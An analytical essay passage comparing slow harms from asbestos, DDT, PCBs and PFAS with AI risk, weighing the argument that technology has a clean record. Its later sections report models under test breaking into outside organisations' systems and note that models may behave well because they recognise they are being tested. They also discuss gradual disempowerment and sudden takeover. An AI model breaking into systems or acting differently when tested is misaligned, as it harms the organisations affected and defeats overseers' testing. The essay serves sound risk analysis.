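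Another bad combination would be a substance that spread as widely as PFOA and was as deadly as asbestos was to insulation workers. PFOA has reached the blood of nearly everyone. By the calculation from the North American union study, mesothelioma would kill about 15 per cent of insulation workers who started the job at 20. A substance with both properties would kill roughly the share of humanity that Bostrom set as his threshold, and only about 5 per cent of the deaths in the first forty years would come in the first twenty.

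Insulation workers breathed heavy asbestos dust for years, while most people carry only traces of PFOA. A chemical that killed 15 per cent of people at trace doses would have to be extraordinarily potent, and it would normally first injure the workers who made it, because their doses are much higher. Workers fell ill from asbestos and PCBs long before governments restricted either. Such early warnings make a worldwide poisoning less likely than luck alone would suggest, as long as someone studies the workers and publishes the results.

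Workers' health gives no such warning of damage to the atmosphere. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary”*, points out that until 1974 CFCs seemed nearly ideal because they were non-toxic, non-flammable and odourless. By then, companies had been making them for about 40 years. No test on rats or factory staff would have shown the danger. Mario Molina and Frank Rowland discovered it by working out what ultraviolet light would do to the molecules high in the atmosphere.

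### Conditions for an unnoticed planetary threat

In 2009 a group of scientists proposed "planetary boundaries", limits on how far people can safely alter the Earth's climate, water, ecosystems and other systems. Chemical pollution was on the list, but without a number. Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, argued that there are probably many separate boundaries for chemicals instead of one. They set out three conditions that a chemical must meet together to pose an unknown threat of this kind:

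1. It has a harmful effect on people, ecosystems or the Earth's systems that nobody knows about.
2. Nobody discovers the effect until it is worldwide.
3. The effect is hard to reverse.

Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026), in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*, judge that CFCs and PFAS meet the conditions. PCBs also fit them well. DDT meets the first two, but bird populations recovered after its use fell, so the third is doubtful. Asbestos fits poorly because it mainly harms people who work with it or live near it, and because doctors knew of one fatal asbestos disease before most of the exposure took place.

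None of the three conditions concerns how severe the effect is, so a chemical could meet them all and do only modest damage. Meeting them therefore does not show that a catastrophe was narrowly avoided. The conditions are more useful for deciding which chemicals to investigate. *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats* (MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues, 2014) uses scenarios to turn them into profiles that researchers can compare with chemicals on the market. Researchers can use such a profile to identify a chemical that would spread and be hard to remove, but not to discover an effect that nobody has thought to test for.

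In January 2022 Linn Persson and 13 colleagues went further and announced that humanity had crossed the boundary for "novel entities", a category that covers synthetic chemicals and plastics. Their main reason was that companies were producing and releasing new substances faster than anyone could assess or monitor them. Kunnas replied that the researchers had found a "societal boundary", a limit on society's capacity for testing, and had not shown where the real boundary was or that humanity had crossed it. He still thought humanity had probably crossed it, and called for a halt to new chemicals until regulators cleared the backlog.

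Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022), in *Response to Comment on “Outside the Safe Operating Space”*, agreed that they had not shown a numerical boundary and called setting a single one "intractable". They defended their conclusion as a precaution, arguing that uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat is no reason to delay action. They also said they were not asking for production to stop. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* similarly calls a boundary for all novel substances "an insurmountable task" and proposes one for PFAS alone.

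Other scientists later did set a number, zero, for substances that nobody has fully assessed. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (Jahnke, Bai and colleagues, 2026) rejects that limit as unattainable and undesirable, because people depend on synthetic materials. Six of the 14 researchers who declared the boundary crossed in 2022 also signed this paper. The paper proposes replacing zero with several measures of how much industry produces, how much accumulates in places such as the polar regions, and what mixtures of pollutants do to living cells.

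Kunnas made the stronger argument about measurement. The 2022 announcement shows that testing has fallen far behind production, but critics of the clean record should not cite it as proof that a chemical catastrophe has happened. The backlog of untested substances supports Bostrom's claim about luck, however. If nobody has assessed most of the substances in use, careful selection cannot explain why none of them has proved disastrous.

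### Gains in health and income

World life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 today, and average income rose several times over. Bostrom, who fears a black ball more than most, still calls the overall effect of invention on people "overwhelmingly positive". He is less sure about animals, because factory farming mistreats so many of them.

The asbestos toll is small beside these gains. The 4.19 million years of healthy life lost in 2019 equal just under five hours for each person alive, or about two weeks over a lifetime of 73 years. If industrial chemistry, through fertilisers, medicines and clean water, caused even a hundredth of the rise in life expectancy, it has added about five months to the average life.

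The average does not show how unevenly the losses fell, since an insulation worker could lose decades of life while most other people lost nothing. The gains also did not depend on every harmful use, since mineral wool could replace asbestos in some uses.

Technology has done much more good than harm, even counting these harms. But that describes its average result, and the clean-record argument depends on a claim about the worst one. A town on a flood plain can prosper for a century from good soil and river trade, but its wealth is no evidence of how high the river can rise.

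## What the chemical record implies about AI

Set out step by step, the clean-record argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- History premise: past technologies have not caused a catastrophe.
- Similarity premise: AI is like past technologies in the ways that affect risk.
- Conclusion: AI probably will not cause a catastrophe.

Critics can use asbestos, DDT, PCBs and PFAS in two ways against the argument that technology has a clean record. They can deny that the record is clean, because some technologies did great damage slowly. They can also point out that a technology may have a clean record only because it is new. The first objection gives a reason to expect slow harms from AI, while the second only makes the absence of harm so far less reassuring.

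### Whether the history premise is false

"Catastrophe" has to mean the same thing in the premise as in the conclusion. The four substances are consistent with the history premise if the word means the death of 15 per cent of humanity, but if the threshold is a thousandth of humanity, asbestos probably makes the premise false, though only just. People can easily confuse the two meanings by checking history against the high threshold and then feeling reassured about everything below it. An argument that keeps to the high threshold is consistent, but its conclusion would still be true if AI killed as many people as asbestos has.

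The argument that technology has a clean record assumes that AI resembles past general-purpose technologies. That assumption can also count against the argument, because those technologies include industrial chemistry, which caused worldwide harms that people took decades to recognise and control. If AI resembles none of them, neither the history of chemistry nor the history of electricity is evidence about how safe AI will be. A defender could answer that AI is like electricity and unlike chemistry. That may be right, but the defender then has to explain what AI and electricity have in common that makes both safe, and the case rests on that explanation instead of on the record.

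Many people who worry about AI think it is unlike any earlier invention, so they can't consistently treat PFAS as a forecast of what AI will do. They can still use the history of these chemicals to show what follows if AI is an ordinary technology, as defenders of technology's record claim.

### A record four years long

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the public has had about four years' experience of chatbots like it. If harm from AI appeared on the same timetable as mesothelioma among North American insulation workers, only (4/40)^4.2 of the 40-year toll would have appeared by now, or about one case in 16,000. There is no particular reason why AI should follow this timetable, which comes from the biology of fibres in human tissue. But if some harm from AI were that slow, four years without visible harm would be almost no evidence against it.

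Having many users can partly make up for a short record. The same formula predicts 0.0035 deaths in four years among a thousand insulation workers, but about 3,500 among a billion people with the same exposure. Doctors would notice 3,500 cases of a very rare cancer, but not 3,500 extra cases of depression, which hundreds of millions of people already have. Four years is also too short to reveal a harm that takes more than ten years to appear, however many users there are.

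The objection that a technology is too new for its harms to have appeared is much weaker for older technologies such as steam engines and electric lighting. Both have been in use for well over a century, long enough for even a harm delayed by 40 years to appear. The objection applies to smartphones and social media, and most of all to AI. A fair historical count should leave out the newest technologies, as it should the newest chemicals.

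### Comparisons with asbestos and PFAS

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compared machine learning with asbestos in the Berkman Klein Center's *What if AI in health care is the next asbestos?* (2019). He said it was everywhere, although "at no point did you explicitly install it", and "possibly" had hidden ill effects that people might regret once it was too hard to remove. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) later reported his view that medical AI could turn out like asbestos if "done wrong". His example was image software that labelled a picture of a cat as guacamole, with complete certainty, after students changed a few pixels.

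That example shows that AI can be unreliable in ways its users do not expect, but not that its harm is delayed. A hospital can check its software's readings against what doctors later find in the same patients, whereas nobody could check in 1965 what an asbestos board would do to the carpenter who sawed it. In *Jonathan Zittrain discusses governance and eccentricities of AI*, DeLillo reports that Zittrain stressed in a later lecture that both AI and asbestos are very useful and "wholesale rather than retail". This is a closer similarity, since a builder or a software company usually makes the choice for the people exposed.

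Zittrain has also written about "intellectual debt", which builds up when people rely on answers they cannot explain. His example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in the late nineteenth century and scientists could explain only in the late twentieth. Aspirin has some serious side effects but proved to be a good drug, so things people use without understanding do not always turn out as badly as asbestos did.

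The writer Cory Doctorow compares AI to asbestos for a different reason. Go Make Things' *AI is the asbestos of the web* quotes him calling AI "the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society". He expects companies to replace workers with AI that cannot do their jobs, and then to lose the AI when investors stop paying for it. The harm would come from dependence on AI rather than from a hidden poison, and it becomes less likely as AI gets better at those jobs.

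The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes the most detailed comparison between AI and PFAS. It contrasts a hiring program that openly rejects a candidate with one that ranks certain candidates a little lower in every search. The rejection is easy to see, but the effect of the rankings builds up over years, and a person who was never called for an interview would find it very hard to prove that the software was the reason.

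The essay is mainly about how American agencies learned to regulate such harms. Until the late 1960s they looked mostly for acute poisoning, which appears within days or weeks. Chemists then learned to detect much smaller traces, and the agencies disagreed about how to estimate the risk of a low dose from high-dose experiments.

Regulators of AI could face the same problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers found that talking to a companion chatbot for five hours a day made 1 per cent of users seriously ill. If the risk is proportional to use, 15 minutes a day would make 0.05 per cent ill, or 500,000 people in a billion, but if 15 minutes is below some safe level, it would make nobody ill. Regulators could not tell from data on heavy users alone which assumption was correct.

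A 1983 report for the US National Academy of Sciences, known as the Red Book, advised agencies to keep their estimate of a risk separate from their decision about how much risk to accept. The essay recommends the same separation for AI, where a developer's choice of test can largely determine in advance whether a model seems fit for release.

The essay also states where the comparison fails. The number of chemicals is fairly limited, while companies keep producing new AI models, and a small adjustment can change how safe a model is. Limits on chatbots also raise questions of free expression that limits on solvents do not. The essay also notes that anyone who picks an analogy for AI is arguing for a way to govern it. For example, people who compare AI to nuclear weapons tend to want arms control, while those who compare it to electricity tend to want investment.

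Rob Bilott, the lawyer whose lawsuits uncovered DuPont's papers on PFOA, discussed the parallel with AI in *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology. In its summary, the centre argues that people respond badly to harms that are "slow-moving and invisible", and that there is only one chance to get AI right before it becomes irreversibly entangled in society. The first point is well supported, but the history of PFAS does not quite support the second. PFOA levels in Americans' blood fell steeply after the phase-out, although the chemical remains in the environment.

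Bilott also mentioned recent EPA rules that required tests of new chemicals before approval. The Center for Humane Technology added a note that the Trump administration had announced plans to roll back the process. A later government can undo reforms made in response to a slow harm.

### Testing the likeness

These comparisons mostly cover two of the features that made the four substances hard to control, hidden harm and difficult removal. The table adds the others.

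| Feature | Asbestos, DDT, PCBs and PFAS | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption | Decades to reach most of the world | More than a billion users by December 2026 |
| Delay before harm appears | Up to several decades | Months for some harms, unknown for others |
| Reversibility | Poor for PCBs and PFAS, good for DDT's effect on birds | Good for models that a company hosts, poor for copies that others have downloaded |
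| Tracing the cause | Easy for mesothelioma, hard for most diseases | Easy for a computer break-in, hard for effects on whole populations |
| Company control of the evidence | Strong for PFOA, weak for DDT | Strong for usage data, weaker for the behaviour of products on sale |

AI has spread much faster than any of the four substances, and faster spread exposes more people before the first warning. If a harm takes ten years to appear, a product that gains 1 per cent of the world's people each year will have reached a tenth of them by then, while one that gains 20 per cent a year will have reached everyone.

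The number of users is a poor measure of how much they rely on AI, though. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after their release. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicted that AI would spread slowly in tasks with serious consequences. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes that prediction, citing an untested update that a hugely influential website had just released. The dispute matters less for diffuse harms, because a very large number of casual users could be enough to cause them.

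Some harms from AI have come to light quickly. In 2026 several models under test broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) recounts four such cases, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It also mentions one in May involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The last two became public within seven months.

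The link between asbestos and mesothelioma took far longer to discover. But a break-in is an acute event, closer to the Beirut explosion than to asbestos, so these cases show only that AI can also cause quick harms. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives less clear-cut examples. The popularity of AI companions, and cases of "AI psychosis" in which chatbots seemed to feed users' delusions, surprised most observers but still became visible within three years of ChatGPT's release. Slower harms, if there are any, would not yet have been identified.

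The lawsuits over ChatGPT show how hard it can be to trace a harm that is spread among many people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and the states have yet to prove their case.

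Plaintiffs who blame a chatbot for delusions or a suicide have an easier task in one respect than asbestos victims, because a court can read what the chatbot wrote. But a transcript does not show what the user would have done without the chatbot, and delusions and suicide have many other causes, as lung cancer does. Measuring the effect on a whole population is harder still. It would require comparing users with similar people who do not use AI, and many people cannot say which group they belong to. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* reports that almost 65 per cent of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI. Asking people about their AI use would therefore have some of the same problems as asking them about their exposure to PFAS.

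Social media may be the best guide to how long it could take to establish AI's harms. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that research on social media's harms remains inconclusive and disputed, whereas in transport it is relatively easy to attribute a harm to a product's failure.

AI companies hold the records of what users type, the results of internal tests, and the first reports of anything that goes wrong. Their disclosures of the break-ins compare well with DuPont's decades of silence about PFOA. However, the owner of a hacked system may discover the intrusion independently, so keeping quiet is risky. A company that found its chatbot was slightly worsening users' judgement would face no such pressure. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the European duty to report serious incidents has important gaps and that American state laws may be badly suited to such events.

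Anyone outside an AI company can open an account and test a chatbot the same day, whereas few laboratories could have looked for PFOA, one of the PFAS, in blood before the 1990s. But outsiders cannot see how the chatbot affects millions of other people, and a study of slow harm would need that evidence.

AI is reversible in a way that the most persistent chemicals are not. A company can switch off a faulty model on its own servers within hours and end the harm, whereas PCBs continue to circulate even after people stop using them. Downloaded models are more like PCBs, because their developers cannot recall the copies. For most AI, the obstacle to removal would be people's dependence on it. Just Security's article suggests, for example, that graduates may soon be unable to write an essay without AI. An employer or a school could in principle reverse that, just as owners of old PCB transformers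 could replace them, but it would be slow and expensive, and each might prefer to let others go first.

### What the normal-technology view already expects

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the similarity premise more fully than almost anyone else in the debate, but they do not conclude that AI will be harmless. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they list mass job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press among the likely risks. They point to the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation along with growth. In their guide, they add that "normal" does not mean predictable.

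The four chemicals are therefore better seen as further examples of what this view predicts than as objections to it. The disagreement is over the more extreme dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research could settle the question. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

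A risk can be speculative in this sense and still be real. In 1961 it was uncertain whether PFOA harmed people at all, and research could have settled much of the question decades earlier than it did. When a risk is speculative, that is a good reason to research it, but it doesn't mean the risk is small.

The chemical record raises a problem for one proposed safeguard, which is that an AI system must perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. According to this argument, if a robot sent to buy paperclips ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down at once. Such trials work when failure is prompt and visible. But DDT passed its trials in Naples and among prison volunteers, and asbestos insulation worked well from the day builders installed it. Gradual adoption would probably expose a reckless robot, but it might not expose a system whose damage took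 years to appear.

Their general remedy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and repair many kinds of damage instead of trying to predict each one. They defended it again in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, against a writer who thinks that AI's unexpected new abilities set it apart from earlier technologies and justify restrictions on what companies may release. In their guide, they say resilience can also help with diffuse risks. It would have helped with DDT, whose effects on birds faded after people stopped using it, but much less with asbestos, because the dust insulation workers had already breathed went on killing them for decades. For harms like that, resilience needs to include long-term monitoring from the start.

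Other critics reject the premise that AI resembles earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies. That is correct. Asbestos and tobacco both spread gradually, and no one could have learned from their spread alone which diseases they caused.

### Survivable harms and systems with goals

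A defender of the clean-record argument can grant all of this and reply that humanity survived the four substances easily. That is true, and most people became healthier and richer in the same period. This is a sound reply to anyone who cites PFAS as evidence that AI will end civilisation. But the defender has then conceded much of the original argument, because a record of serious harms that humanity survived is not a clean record. A government that expected another harm on the scale of asbestos would have good reason to prepare for it.

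A more basic objection to the comparison is that chemicals do not pursue goals. PCBs drifted to the Arctic because of their physical properties. They did not look for weaknesses in the regulations or act to prevent their removal. Some people fear AI because an advanced system might do both, and studying PCBs cannot show how likely that is.

An AI system, like a chemical, can cause slow harm without having harmful goals. A ranking program could disadvantage the same applicants for twenty years while aiming only to predict whom an employer will hire. Whether a system has goals matters much more for safety testing. A chemical behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a river under the same conditions, so when a test misleads, it is because the testers chose the wrong things to measure. An AI system might behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge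 that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct, partly by using AI. If they are wrong, test results for AI could be less trustworthy than the animal studies that regulators relied on for chemicals.

In the history of PFOA, people did the concealing. With AI, a regulator might have to allow for the model distorting results as well as the company hiding them.

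### Gradual loss of control

The chemical record is most relevant to theories in which AI causes harm gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gases, whose individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

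The paper illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments cannot cooperate because nobody trusts anyone, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

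PFAS and PCBs are good evidence for the first half of this story, since thousands of separate decisions, each minor and mostly legal, added up to worldwide contamination before governments acted. They offer no support for the second half, because damage from the four substances accumulated without making the economy or the state noticeably more fragile, and none of it set off a chain of further disasters. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. But most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so it is better evidence that shocks spread quickly than that they cause permanent collapse.

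*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power to AI without a cyberattack. The paper's premise is that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of national income. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them, and people will have less power to object. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes.

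Such a change might be hard to see. In the milder version of the scenario, the economy grows quickly and many people live comfortably on investments or government payments but lose influence over what the economy produces. Anyone who judged AI by income and life expectancy would find a clean record.

The obvious reply is that a slow process leaves time to correct it. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, develops this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), arguing that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People who lose work or influence usually organise, protest and vote, so a society would be unlikely to slide into disaster without resisting. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

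The history of the four substances partly supports each side. Societies pushed back against all of them, which supports Jedlička. But the time from the first credible warning to a major restriction was 27 years for DDT, the quickest of the four, and 85 years for asbestos. When a harm is slow, people have time to correct it only if someone is looking for it and has the power to act.

Resistance to AI has also begun much earlier. Nobody campaigned against PCBs in 1929, and DuPont had used PFOA for about half a century before residents near its West Virginia plant sued it. States were suing OpenAI within four years of ChatGPT's release. If early opposition leads to early restrictions, AI could be easier to correct than the chemicals were.

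The people who got chemical harms corrected had some leverage. Selikoff relied on union records, insurers had money at stake, and the C8 study came out of a residents' lawsuit. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken this sort of leverage, as unions lost their bargaining power and laws became too complicated for ordinary people to use. The chemical record cannot test that argument. If they are right, the delays with asbestos and PFOA are optimistic estimates of how long correction would take with AI, because they come from societies that still needed their workers. Oil states depend less on their citizens' labor, so they are a more relevant comparison for that part of the argument.

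Narayanan and Kapoor think the gradual dangers are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also object that Kasirzadeh's version still depends heavily on attackers. They worry more about companies and governments using AI in their own interests. The chemical cases are closer to this concern, since PFOA got into drinking water without an attack.

### Sudden takeover

Asbestos, DDT, PCBs and PFAS provide very little evidence about a sudden takeover by AI. A takeover would require a system that could plan, acquire resources and defeat human opposition, and chemicals can do none of these things. So neither the harm these chemicals did nor humanity's survival of it should change estimates of the risk much. Those estimates have to rest on other evidence, such as experiments on how AI systems behave when they have the chance to escape control.

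Governments restricted each of the four chemicals only after it had visibly harmed people or wildlife. Waiting allowed more slow harm to build up, but the approach eventually worked because there was still something left to protect. With a sudden AI takeover, there might be no decisive evidence until it happened. Regulators would have to decide how seriously to take weaker signs, such as the break-ins of 2026, and act on them before anyone had been badly hurt.
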